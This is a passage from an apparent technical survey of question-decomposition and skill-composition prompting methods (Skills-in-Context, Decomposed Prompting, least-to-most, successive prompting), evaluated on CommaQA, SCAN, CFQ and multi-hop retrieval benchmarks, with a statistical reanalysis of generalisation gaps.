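The skills in this task are finding the length of a list, finding its largest number and adding two numbers. The model could already do all three, which may be why including the skill list in the prompt helped so little. Removing the skill list from the CommaQA prompt could lower performance more, since it would also remove most of the examples of splitting questions and reading facts.

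Chen and colleagues also examined 50 of ChatGPT's errors on each of four tasks, including CommaQA. They distinguished poor execution of a listed skill from missing skills, wrong combinations of skills, and copying mistakes. For CommaQA, they identified question splitting as a complex skill that the model had not fully mastered. Because splitting is on the skill list, a bad split counts as poor execution of a skill, although most people would call it a failure to compose. The categories therefore do not show whether ChatGPT's remaining problem was composition.

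### When examples of the parts do harm

Listing and naming skills may help, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that adding examples of each skill often made models worse at the combined task.

They used nine tasks, each combining two simple operations on words or numbers. In one, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". So "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad", and "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". The models could already produce opposites, but had to infer the symbols' meanings from the examples.

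Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each simple task and up to ten of the combined task, in random order. Adding examples of the combined task generally improved accuracy, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. Going from 2 to 30 examples of each simple task lowered Llama-13B's average accuracy by 7.5%.

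The models often performed only one of the two operations, and adding examples of the first operation made them more likely to perform only the first. They relied heavily on the symbols to identify relevant examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the question with parentheses, which didn't match the symbols in the simple examples, adding simple examples had little effect.

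Chain-of-thought examples did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues added the intermediate result to each combined example, but accuracy still fell as the number of simple examples rose. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as its first step. In the second step, it should only have swapped the two words, but it also took their opposites again and ended with "Respect Grow".

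A different format helped more. Every example had numbered slots, with question marks for the missing ones. An example of opposites filled the first two slots and left the third blank, while an example of swapping left the first blank. The model could then see which part of the combined task each example belonged to. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined task:

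| Model | No steps | Chain-of-thought | Numbered slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distill-8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-distill-70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

Chain-of-thought examples raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of five. Numbered slots gave the best score for ten of the 12.

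Liu and colleagues also show mathematically why matching examples to steps should help. Suppose a task chains $T$ operations, each from a set of $H$ possibilities. A learner that sees only the inputs and outputs of the whole task can keep its error rate below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(T \ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

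If the learner knows which step each example illustrates, the number it needs for each step is only

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_0}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{T}{\delta}\right)$$

where any two operations differ on more than a share $\epsilon_0$ of inputs. With eight operations and $\delta = 0.05$, the expressions in brackets are 7.2 and 5.8 for two steps, but 23.8 and 7.4 for ten. Knowing the steps therefore matters more as the chain gets longer. The proofs establish that a suitable learning method exists, which leaves open whether language models use anything like it.

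Differences in the prompts may partly explain why these results differ from Chen and colleagues'. A Skills-in-Context prompt describes each skill in words, separately from the exemplars, and names the skill used at each step. Liu and colleagues' basic prompts mixed unlabelled examples together, and the simple examples could greatly outnumber the combined ones. Their numbered slots serve much the same purpose as Chen and colleagues' skill names, and they suggest that phrases like "by the Pythagorean Theorem" could serve as labels in ordinary text.

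Llama-65B appears in both studies, and labels helped it in both, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation. The tasks may matter, since the skills Chen and colleagues tested were mostly familiar operations, while Liu and colleagues' models had to learn what new symbols meant. A direct test would use both kinds of prompt on the same task.

### Models that reason without being asked

Both studies assume that the prompt must elicit written reasoning. By 2026, developers routinely train models to reason before they answer, so a question alone can produce a long chain of thought. The model may even split the question into sub-questions within that response, as the Skills-in-Context exemplars do.

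Exemplars can still affect models with some of this training. The two DeepSeek models in Liu and colleagues' study were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Chain-of-thought examples raised their scores by 2.5 and 14.6 points, and numbered slots added another 14.4 and 2.8. This may be because a prompt of input-output pairs encourages a model to continue the pattern instead of reasoning first. The study did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5, so it is unclear how much the format matters for those models.

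Researchers who want to measure direct answering now have to stop the model from reasoning in writing, or check that it hasn't, as Greenblatt and Subramani did. Written reasoning can make a very large difference to the score, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's questions. Researchers who report a "zero-shot" score for a 2026 model therefore need to say whether the model reasoned first. If it did, comparing the score with GPT-3's zero-shot results would confuse the effect of a better model with the effect of writing out the steps.

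## Splitting the question into separate calls

A chain-of-thought exemplar has to show a model both how to plan the steps and how to carry them out. Decomposed Prompting uses a separate prompt for each task. One call writes a sub-question and another answers it, so neither prompt needs examples of the other task. Researchers tested this and related methods in 2022, mostly on versions of GPT-3 that have since been replaced, so the scores below are of historical interest. The procedure is still a good way to see what splitting a question involves.

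### The algorithm

Khot and colleagues divide the work between a decomposer, a set of handlers and a controller. The decomposer is a language model whose prompt contains questions with worked plans. Each handler answers one type of sub-question. The controller is an ordinary program that passes text between them:

1. The controller sends the decomposer the new question.
2. The decomposer writes one sub-question and names the handler that should answer it.
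3. The controller fills in any reference to an earlier answer, such as "#1", and sends the sub-question to that handler.
4. The controller appends the handler's answer to the decomposer's prompt.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the decomposer writes a marker that means "end of questions". The controller then returns the latest answer.

The record of a finished run is what Khot and colleagues call a prompting program:

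$$P = \big((f_1, Q_1, A_1), \ldots, (f_k, Q_k, A_k)\big)$$

Here $f_i$ is the handler, $Q_i$ is the sub-question, $A_i$ is its answer, and $A_k$ is the final answer. The decomposer's exemplars have the same form. For a new question, the decomposer writes only $f_i$ and $Q_i$, and the handler supplies each $A_i$.

A handler can be a language model with its own few-shot prompt, a conventional program such as a search engine, or another decomposer. Khot and colleagues compare the handlers to a software library, whose functions a programmer can test and replace one at a time. They found that text-davinci-002 was bad at picking out the letter at a given position in a word, so they split that job further, into one prompt that lists the letters with their positions and another that picks an item from the list. A handler can also call itself. One of their handlers reverses a long list by halving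 it repeatedly until each piece has fewer than four items, which is short enough for the model to reverse reliably.

### Ten calls for one question

The question about the actors in Erowid-winning movies, which Khot and colleagues used as a chain-of-thought exemplar, also appears in the decomposer's prompt. If a model had to answer it afresh, the run would look like this:

| The decomposer writes | Handler calls | Answer after merging |
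|---|---|---|
| "Which movies were given the Erowid award?" | 1 | Dewbar, Caudacite |
| "Who are the actors in the movie #1?", for each film | 2 | Wetherality, Lougerière, Gigabut |
| "Which awards were given to #2?", for each actor | 3 | Aniconder, Trifogation |
| The end marker | 0 | |

The words "for each" stand for CommaQA's project operator. The controller carries out this operator, merging the results and removing repeats. In the last round, the handler returns the Aniconder twice and the Trifogation once.

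The run takes six handler calls and four decomposer calls, ten in all, where chain-of-thought prompting takes one. In general, if a plan has $k$ steps and step $i$ covers $n_i$ items, the number of calls is

$$(k + 1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i$$

The total computation grows with both the number of hops and the length of the intermediate lists. Each of the six handler calls also repeats the facts of the whole world and includes the handler's examples. The delay grows more slowly than the computation because the calls within a row are independent and can run at the same time.

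The operator is optional, since the decomposer could instead write a separate sub-question for each film and each actor, which would raise the total here from ten calls to 13. Khot and colleagues tried this on a simpler task, joining letters taken from several words, and got the same scores. Writing every sub-question makes the method less sensitive to a badly formatted list, but the decomposer may skip an item, repeat one or change the order.

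### One handler or three

Khot and colleagues tested two versions on CommaQA. The coarse version has one handler for all single-hop questions, and the fine version has three: one for birth years and countries, one for people's roles in films, and one for awards. The decomposer's six plans differ between the versions only in the handler names.

Every handler prompt has eight examples, two for each of four small worlds. In the coarse prompt that Khot and colleagues print, four of the eight are about roles in films, three are about awards and one is about a birth year. None is about who comes from a country. The fine version has room for eight examples of each type. It scored marginally higher, but someone has to write three times as many examples, and the decomposer can now name the wrong handler.

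### Why separate calls should help with new combinations

For the question about the awards won by directors of Hallowcock-winning movies, the decomposer can reuse the Erowid plan by changing only "actors" to "directors" in one sub-question. It can do this without reading any facts about films, so nothing in its prompt distracts from the plan.

The handler then receives "Who are the directors in the movie Zalate?" and has to find the entry that names Monsterscar as the director. It never receives the original question, so a new combination is no harder for it than a familiar one, as long as the lookups are equally easy. Only the decomposer has to deal with the new combination, and its task is short.

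CommaQA's original lookup programs rejected questions worded like the one about Zalate, but a language model can answer them. Using a language model therefore solves a vocabulary problem, which is separate from composition.

Some of the lookups are also unfamiliar. The only example about directing in the printed coarse prompt goes from a person to that person's films, so the handler has to go from a film to its director without an example. Any capable language model should manage this, and Khot and colleagues found that Decomposed Prompting did not lose accuracy on CommaQA's new combinations, whereas chain-of-thought prompting did.

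The letter-joining task gives cleaner evidence about what separate prompts contribute. The prompts showed how to join the first, fourth or last letters of three words, and the test was to join the third letters of up to five words. One of the chain-of-thought prompts spelled out every step in Decomposed Prompting, including numbering the letters. Decomposed Prompting still scored close to 100% as the lists grew, while the chain-of-thought scores dropped. Since the steps were the same, the advantage must have come from teaching and performing them separately. Both methods made the same kinds of error, such as giving "c" as the third letter of "Nancy", but chain-of-thought prompting made them more often.

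### Other ways to write and answer sub-questions

Three other methods from 2022 also use sub-questions. They differ in who writes the sub-questions, when, and who answers them:

| Method | Who writes the sub-questions | When | Who answers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | The model, in its response | One at a time, after each answer | The same model in the same response, or a search engine |
| Least-to-most | The model, with a prompt for splitting | All before the first answer | The same model, with a different prompt |
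| Successive | The model, with exemplars chosen for each step | One at a time, after each answer | The same model with other exemplars, a fine-tuned model, or a calculator |
| Decomposed Prompting | The decomposer | One at a time, after each answer | The handler that the decomposer names |

Self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed along with the compositionality gap, is the closest to chain-of-thought prompting. *DialCoT Meets PPO* (2023) describes the model as writing its questions and answers with connecting words such as "Follow up" and "Intermediate answer". Without a search engine, the model does all of this in one response, so self-ask is decomposition prompting in the full sense only when something outside the response supplies the answers.

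A later sub-question often needs the bridge entity, which comes from answering an earlier one. For this reason, the system described in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) writes sub-questions one at a time when a question has a bridge. It writes them all at once for comparisons, such as which of two basketball players played for more teams, because the question already names both players.

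Placeholders such as "#1" solve part of this problem. On CommaQA-E, a decomposer could write the whole plan in advance, because the choice of steps does not depend on earlier answers. On CommaQA-I it does, so the decomposer needs the result of each lookup before it can choose the next.

The method most similar to Decomposed Prompting is successive prompting, which Dua, Gupta and colleagues tested on DROP in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (2022). To find who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of an American football game, the model first writes a question about the lengths of all the field goals in that half and gets 12, 42 and 33 yards. Its next question is which number is largest, and its last is who kicked the 42-yard goal. Before each call, the system searches a collection of worked examples for the ones most similar to the current step. A chain-of-thought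 prompt contains only examples that resemble the whole question, so it can leave out useful examples of a single step.

Scores on DROP were low with GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, and successive prompting improved them only slightly. It had an F1 of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for chain-of-thought prompting and 24.9 for plain exemplars. Giving the arithmetic to a calculator raised the F1 of successive prompting to 31.9.

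### Least-to-most prompting, from SCAN to CFQ

Least-to-most prompting gave the most striking early result on new combinations. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model list simpler problems and then solve them in order, ending with the original problem. Each solution was added to the prompt for the next. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", the list is "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". Each longer command adds only a little to one that the model has already translated.

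The table shows accuracy on SCAN's length split, where the test commands need longer action sequences than the training commands:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exemplars | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts used the same examples of translating commands. Least-to-most added eight examples of splitting commands, which accounted for nearly all of code-davinci-002's improvement from failure to success. Of the 13 remaining errors, six involved "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven the model treated "after" as "and".

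However, SCAN is unusually easy to split. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a one-response version of least-to-most prompting raised accuracy only from 61.0% to 62.4%. The gain was larger on problems with at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%.

Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, explain why the SCAN method does not carry over directly to CFQ, a set of questions about films and companies generated by Keysers and colleagues. CFQ's sentences are more varied than SCAN's, which makes them harder to split. CFQ also uses over 50 types and relations, too many to demonstrate in one short prompt. Finally, a phrase can need different translations in different sentences. "Art director" sometimes translates to a relation between a person and a film and sometimes to a person's profession, so the model can't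 translate the phrase separately and insert the result later.

Drozdov and colleagues' version has the model work out the sentence's grammar in several calls. A program then uses that structure to select four to 35 relevant exemplars from a pool of 1,000 and to produce a series of sentences that lead up to the original. Each sentence is complete, so the model has the context it needs to translate "art director". With code-davinci-002, the method averaged 95.0% on CFQ's three splits with high compound divergence. The best earlier system, a specialised one trained on the full training set, had reached 90.9%. On COGS, another test of translating sentences into formal expressions, the method scored 99.2%, about the same as the best specialised systems.

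Splitting accounts for only part of this success. On 500 of the CFQ questions, prompting with plain exemplars scored 80.8%, chain-of-thought prompting 87.2% and the least-to-most method 94.4%. The networks that Keysers and colleagues trained from scratch had averaged less than 20% on CFQ's hard splits, so most of the improvement since then came with a large pretrained model and well-chosen exemplars. The seven-point gap between chain-of-thought and least-to-most can't be attributed to splitting alone, because the chain-of-thought exemplars were chosen by shared words and the least-to-most exemplars by sentence structure.

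### How errors pass from call to call

Splitting a question into separate calls creates more places for errors to enter. In Khot and colleagues' question about writers born in 1933, the final list lacked one of two awards because a single sub-answer was wrong. One of the writers, Haldron, wrote Polytetrafluoromethane, Skia and Warpstone, but the handler returned only Skia and Warpstone. The controller therefore never generated a question about which award Polytetrafluoromethane had won. The plan was correct, but this omission would have left the list incomplete even if every later call was correct.

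*THOR* (2026) describes such runs as locally coherent but globally wrong. *GRASP* (2026) lists the same limitation in its own system, which cannot revise a sub-answer after accepting it and keeps making calls even when the chain can no longer succeed.

If any mistake spoils the final answer, then for a run with $N$ handler calls

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{plan}) \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N$$

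where $p_j$ is the chance that call $j$ is right if everything before it was right. Suppose the plan is correct 98% of the time and every call has the same chance of success. The chance of a correct final answer is then:

| Chance that each call is right | 2 calls | 6 calls | 12 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| 95% | 88% | 72% | 53% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 87% |

A two-hop question about one person takes two handler calls, and the Erowid question takes six. A three-hop question that goes through four people and seven films would take twelve. If a question takes six calls and each is right 95% of the time, a perfect planner would raise the result by only about 1.5 points, while handlers that were right 99% of the time would raise it by 20. For long lists, improving the handlers is therefore much more useful than improving the planner.

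Errors still compound with chain-of-thought prompting, because a model that writes everything in one response has to do the same six lookups. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that the chance of an error-free response also falls exponentially with its length. Separate calls improve overall accuracy if they make each lookup reliable enough to outweigh mistakes in planning and in choosing handlers.

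The formula can be too pessimistic, because some errors cancel out. In the Erowid run, both Wetherality and Lougerière won the Aniconder, so the final list survives if the handler finds nothing for one of them. Suppose the first three calls all have to be right, and a failed award lookup returns nothing. With calls that succeed 95% of the time, the chance that all the handler calls together produce the right list is

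$$0.95^3 \times 0.95 \times (1 - 0.05^2) \approx 0.81$$

compared with $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ if every call mattered. This protection disappears if the handler names a wrong award instead of returning nothing, since exact match also penalises additions.

Most of the evidence suggests that errors come mainly from answering the sub-questions, rather than from planning them. Khot and colleagues found that most errors on CommaQA were wrong sub-answers. *PRISM* (2025) attributes only eight of 100 failures on HotpotQA and MuSiQue to decomposition, for instance to sub-questions that were too fine-grained. Dua and colleagues found a larger share of planning errors among 50 mistakes by GPT-J on DROP: 40% came from wrong sub-answers, 30% from a wrong next question, and 28% from kinds of reasoning that the examples did not cover. One question was how many of an organisation's personnel were not civil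 servants. The model should have subtracted the civil servants from the total, but it tried to subtract from 100, as it would for a question about percentages.

Dua and colleagues also replaced one component at a time with a fine-tuned model. A better question-writer raised F1 on DROP only from 30.8 to 31.4, while a better answerer raised it to 40.3. Replacing both raised it to 51.3, so the better question-writer helped much more when paired with the better answerer.

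To stop errors before they spread, the system in *Hi-Q* (2026) marks a sub-question as unresolved when the text does not answer it, then refines the question. Starting from several alternative splits and voting on the results brought only small gains on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, which *Hi-Q* interprets as a sign that bad splits rarely affect the final answer. This is reassuring about sub-questions that the text does not answer, but the check would not have caught the Haldron error, because two of the three films looked like a good answer.

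Another remedy is to repeat each call and vote. Meyerson and colleagues repeat a step until one answer is $v$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

$$\frac{p^v}{p^v + (1-p)^v}$$

For $p = 0.95$ and a lead of two votes, this probability is 99.7%. Six such steps with a 98% reliable plan would give a correct result 96% of the time, up from 72% without voting. Using this method, Meyerson and colleagues completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without an error. But they fixed the division into steps in advance, whereas a multi-hop system has to find it. Voting also depends on errors varying between attempts, because if a handler misses the same film every time, the wrong list will win the vote.

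### Splitting questions for a search engine

In CommaQA the facts are already in the prompt. When a system has to search a large collection of text for them, splitting the question also helps because the bridge entity may be the best search term. In Khot and colleagues' example, the question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The decomposer's first sub-question is which company made it. The handler searches Wikipedia, reads the results and returns "Mack Rides" along with the paragraphs it found. The next sub-question is which country Mack Rides is from, and a search for that name finds the article on the company.

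A final handler then receives the original question and all the paragraphs, and answers the question again from scratch. A wrong sub-answer does less harm here than in the CommaQA version, because the final handler can ignore it if the searches still found the right text. The experiment therefore tests splitting mainly as a way to find documents.

Khot and colleagues compared this system with a model that had no documents and one that searched once, using the whole question. They used 300 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar dataset with questions such as when the director of a certain film died. The reader was either code-davinci-002 or one of Google's smaller Flan-T5 models. A GPT-3-sized model always wrote the sub-questions, because the smaller models could not reliably produce the required format.

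Splitting the question beat having no documents in every setting. It also beat the single search in every setting except HotpotQA with code-davinci-002, where the two did about equally well.

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), by Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, shares some authors with the Decomposed Prompting paper and gives that method's F1 scores as numbers. It proposes a system that alternates between writing one sentence of reasoning and searching with that sentence, without any sub-questions. All the scores below come from code-davinci-002, but the Decomposed Prompting row uses a different sample of questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

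| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 |
| One search with the whole question | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 |
| Search after each sentence of reasoning | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 |
| Decomposed Prompting | 53.5 | 70.8 | 30.9 |

For self-ask with Google Search and text-davinci-002, the same paper quotes exact-match scores of 40.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 15.2 on MuSiQue's two-hop questions. The search engine, the model and the measure all differ, so comparing the scores gives little evidence about which way of splitting is better.

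Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues suggest that Decomposed Prompting did well on 2WikiMultihopQA because its questions follow a few patterns that are easy to split, and that HotpotQA and MuSiQue lack such patterns. The method may also have brought no gain on HotpotQA because many of the questions do not need splitting, as Min and colleagues found, and because code-davinci-002 could answer many of them without any search. These two reasons cannot fully explain the result, because searching after each sentence added seven points on HotpotQA with the same model. More searching could evidently help, but the sub-questions were not an effective way to do it.

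## CommaQA scores by prompting method and what the gap measures

Khot and colleagues were the first to compare prompting methods on CommaQA-E, the set of questions about films, when they introduced Decomposed Prompting in 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting did worse on the compositional split than on the test split, while Decomposed Prompting did slightly better. This could mean that splitting a question corrects a failure to compose. Chen and colleagues later published a fuller set of scores with the same pattern. However, two of their three models also did worse on the compositional split when the prompt contained no exemplars. A prompt without exemplars can't make some combinations more familiar than others, so the generalisation gap between the splits must measure something besides composition.

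### The first comparison

Khot and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and averaged results over three sets of prompts. Decomposed Prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting with every set and on both splits. Its score was slightly higher on the compositional split, which Khot and colleagues attribute to that split's relations being easier for the models that answered the sub-questions.

These scores come from the shortened worlds that Khot and colleagues made to fit several exemplars into a prompt. The Erowid question requires eight facts out of 44, or 18%, whereas an average question in the standard set requires 7.5 out of 169, or about 4%. The prompted models therefore had a much easier reading task than the fine-tuned models. On the standard worlds, Khot and colleagues found that T5-Large with help from gold facts scored 42.2 on the test split and 37.0 on the compositional split,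 a gap of 5.2 points. On CommaQA-N, the numeric set, its score fell from 44.7 to 2.0. No prompted model has shown so large a drop on CommaQA-E.

Khot and colleagues also repeated their comparison with two weaker models, text-davinci-001 and the smaller text-curie-001, after shortening the prompts again. Both methods scored lower with the weaker models, but Decomposed Prompting kept its lead until the scores approached zero with text-curie-001. We would expect this pattern if most errors come from single lookups, since a good plan is of little use to a model that cannot find a film's director in the text.

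### Five prompts and three models

Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of prompt and ran Decomposed Prompting using its original code. The table gives exact-match scores in percent. A negative gap means the model did better on the new combinations.

| Model | Prompt | Test | Compositional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Zero-shot | 12.0 | 16.3 | −4.3 |
| | Few-shot | 15.0 | 24.6 | −9.6 |
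| | Chain-of-thought | 27.0 | 30.8 | −3.8 |
| | Decomposed Prompting | 32.0 | 40.4 | −8.4 |
| | Skills-in-Context | 44.0 | 52.0 | −8.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot | 34.0 | 26.8 | 7.2 |
| | Few-shot | 42.0 | 33.5 | 8.5 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 44.0 | 38.2 | 5.8 |
| | Decomposed Prompting | 58.0 | 66.6 | −8.6 |
| | Skills-in-Context | 66.0 | 74.8 | −8.8 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | 42.0 | 30.6 | 11.4 |
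| | Few-shot | 47.0 | 40.3 | 6.7 |
| | Chain-of-thought | 55.0 | 46.4 | 8.6 |
| | Decomposed Prompting | 64.0 | 73.5 | −9.5 |
| | Skills-in-Context | 70.0 | 80.8 | −10.8 |

Chen and colleagues also tried LLaMA2-70B with Skills-in-Context only. It scored 46.7 and 55.9, a gap of −9.2.

The five prompts rank in the same order for every model and both splits, with zero-shot last and Skills-in-Context first. For text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, the gap is negative with Decomposed Prompting and Skills-in-Context and positive with the other three prompts. The sign changes because the compositional scores rise more than the test scores. Moving from chain-of-thought to Decomposed Prompting adds 9 points to ChatGPT's test score and 27.1 to its compositional score. For text-davinci-003, the gains are 14 and 28.4 points. LLaMA-65B has a negative gap with every prompt, including those that scored very low.

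The gap is a poor guide to how well a method handles new combinations. LLaMA-65B with plain exemplars has almost the same gap as ChatGPT with Decomposed Prompting, but LLaMA-65B answered 24.6% of the new questions correctly and ChatGPT answered 73.5%.

All these models are now obsolete. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues) found that decomposition improves accuracy less in frontier models, so the size of the advantage in the table is a poor guide to its size in current models.

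### A gap without exemplars

ChatGPT's gap is 8.6 points with chain-of-thought prompting and 11.4 points without exemplars, and text-davinci-003's gap also rises, from 5.8 to 7.2. Because the gap remains when there are no exemplars, these results suggest that it doesn't simply measure how often a model fails to recombine steps that the exemplars showed it.

Khot and colleagues split CommaQA according to which patterns appear in its 8,000 training questions, and none of the prompted models trained on those questions. Pretraining could have made some combinations more familiar than others, but the split wasn't based on pretraining data. The two splits must therefore differ in difficulty or form, at least for ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. The difference also depends on the model, and LLaMA-65B scored slightly higher on the compositional questions.

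### How the new questions differ

Some of the differences are visible in the six small worlds that Khot and colleagues print in their prompts, each with three people and four films. The table compares the six familiar patterns with the new pattern about directors' awards. The averages weight the familiar patterns equally and assume that every year, country and award in a world is equally likely to appear in a question.

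| Average in the six printed worlds | Familiar patterns | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 2.7 | 3 |
| Handler calls with Decomposed Prompting | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Items in the correct answer | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of guessing the answer, given its type | 15% | 33% |

The new questions have shorter answers, which are easier to get exactly right. A model that finds each item in an answer independently with 80% probability, and never adds a wrong one, would get 63% of the familiar questions and 77% of the new ones right. The gap would be about −15 points even though the model composed equally well on both.

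The lookups are easier too. Every film in these worlds has exactly one director and every person has exactly one award, so the last two steps of the new chain return one item per call. Looking up the films a person produced, wrote or acted in usually returns two or three, and a model can easily overlook one, as in the Haldron error. This may be what Khot and colleagues meant by easier relations.

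The last row of the table concerns guessing. In each world, the three people have only two different awards among them, so a question about people's awards has three possible non-empty answers, compared with seven for questions about film awards and 15 for questions about films. On the new pattern, a model that ignored the question and always named the award that two of the three people had won would be right in 10 of the 18 possible cases, or 56%. A comparable shortcut for the familiar patterns, listing every film or award of the type requested, would be right about 32% of the time. LLaMA-65B's negative gaps are therefore not evidence that it composed well, since a weak model that often guesses could produce them.

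A model can also misread the question and still answer correctly. If it followed the familiar pattern and looked up actors instead of directors, it would still give the right answer in six of the 18 cases.

However, the new pattern has slightly more hops on average than the familiar ones, which makes it harder. An extra hop is especially hard for a model that answers without writing its steps, which could explain why ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 did worse on the new questions with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Once a prompt gets them to perform the hops reliably, the extra hop matters less and they benefit from the shorter lists.

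ChatGPT's chain-of-thought scores fit this account less well, because it wrote out its steps and still did worse on the new questions. It may have copied the exemplars too closely, for example by looking up actors. A simple test would be to count how many of its wrong answers matched the actors' awards.

These calculations cover only one new pattern, and the compositional split may contain others with longer answers. They show that the printed worlds can produce a negative gap as large as the one Chen and colleagues observed, but they don't show that this fully explains it.

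### Subtracting the zero-shot gap

One way to allow for the difference between the splits is to treat the zero-shot gap as a control. Let $T_m$ and $N_m$ be the test and compositional scores with prompt $m$, and $T_0$ and $N_0$ the zero-shot scores. The corrected gap is

$$(T_m - N_m) - (T_0 - N_0) = (T_m - T_0) - (N_m - N_0)$$

The corrected gap is the improvement over zero-shot prompting on the test split minus the improvement on the compositional split. Chain-of-thought exemplars raised ChatGPT's test score by 13.0 points and its compositional score by 15.8, so the corrected gap is −2.8 points. If the exemplars had helped only with the combinations they show, the corrected gap would be positive.

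| Corrected gap | LLaMA-65B | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | −5.3 | 1.3 | −4.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.5 | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| Decomposed Prompting | −4.1 | −15.8 | −20.9 |
| Skills-in-Context | −3.7 | −16.0 | −22.2 |

After the correction, there is no sign that plain or chain-of-thought exemplars helped less with new combinations; the largest positive value is 1.3 points. This seriously weakens the claim that chain-of-thought prompting generalises poorly on CommaQA, because the method's whole gap could come from a difference that was already present without exemplars.

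The large negative values for the other two prompts are harder to interpret. A model can't be better than perfect at composing, so −20.9 does not simply measure a lack of composition failures. Decomposed Prompting must have improved something that matters more for the compositional questions. This could be better planning, or accurate reading combined with short lists.

The correction also assumes that the difference in difficulty would be the same with any prompt, which is doubtful. The same questions gave zero-shot gaps of −4.3, 7.2 and 11.4 points for the three models, so the difference depends partly on the model. Changing the prompt alters how a model works through a question, so it would also change the opposing effects of extra hops and shorter lists.

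A second assumption is that none of the zero-shot gap comes from a failure to compose. ChatGPT might be worse at chaining a film, its director and the director's award than at chaining the familiar steps, whatever exemplars are in the prompt. Subtracting the zero-shot gap would then remove that failure along with the irrelevant differences. The corrected gap can therefore show only whether exemplars help more with the combinations they contain, which is a narrower question than whether the model can compose.

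Finally, the correction counts every point equally, wherever it falls on the scale. Raising a score from 12% to 22% may take a much bigger improvement than raising it from 45% to 55%. We can instead compare odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For each prompt, we divide the odds on the test split by the odds on the compositional split, then divide that by the same ratio for zero-shot prompting. A value of 1 means the prompt helped equally on both splits. For Decomposed Prompting with ChatGPT, the value is 0.39, so the compositional split still gained much more. With LLaMA-65B, it is 0.99, and the apparent advantage of 4.1 points disappears.

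### Small samples

Labels on the test files in the Allen Institute for AI's *DecomP* code repository indicate 100 questions for the test split and 300 for the compositional split. Chen and colleagues' test scores for the three main models are all whole numbers, which fits 100 questions. Most of their compositional scores do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 300, so they may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions. The margins below assume 100 and 300 questions.

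If $T$ and $N$ are proportions, the 95% margin of error for a gap is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{100} + \frac{N(1-N)}{300}}$$

For ChatGPT with chain-of-thought prompting, this gives a margin of 11.3 points, more than the gap of 8.6. The margins for the 15 gaps range from 7.6 to 11.3 points, and only three gaps are larger in absolute size than their margins: ChatGPT's zero-shot gap (11.4 ± 11.0), its Skills-in-Context gap (−10.8 ± 10.0) and LLaMA-65B's few-shot gap (−9.6 ± 8.5). With 15 comparisons, one gap could easily exceed its margin by chance.

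Decomposed Prompting and Skills-in-Context have negative gaps for every model, but these gaps are not independent evidence if, as seems likely, every model answered the same questions. If the 100 test questions happened to be unusually hard, all the gaps would shift in the same direction. Several questions may also share a world, as in the standard set, which would make the true margins of error wider.

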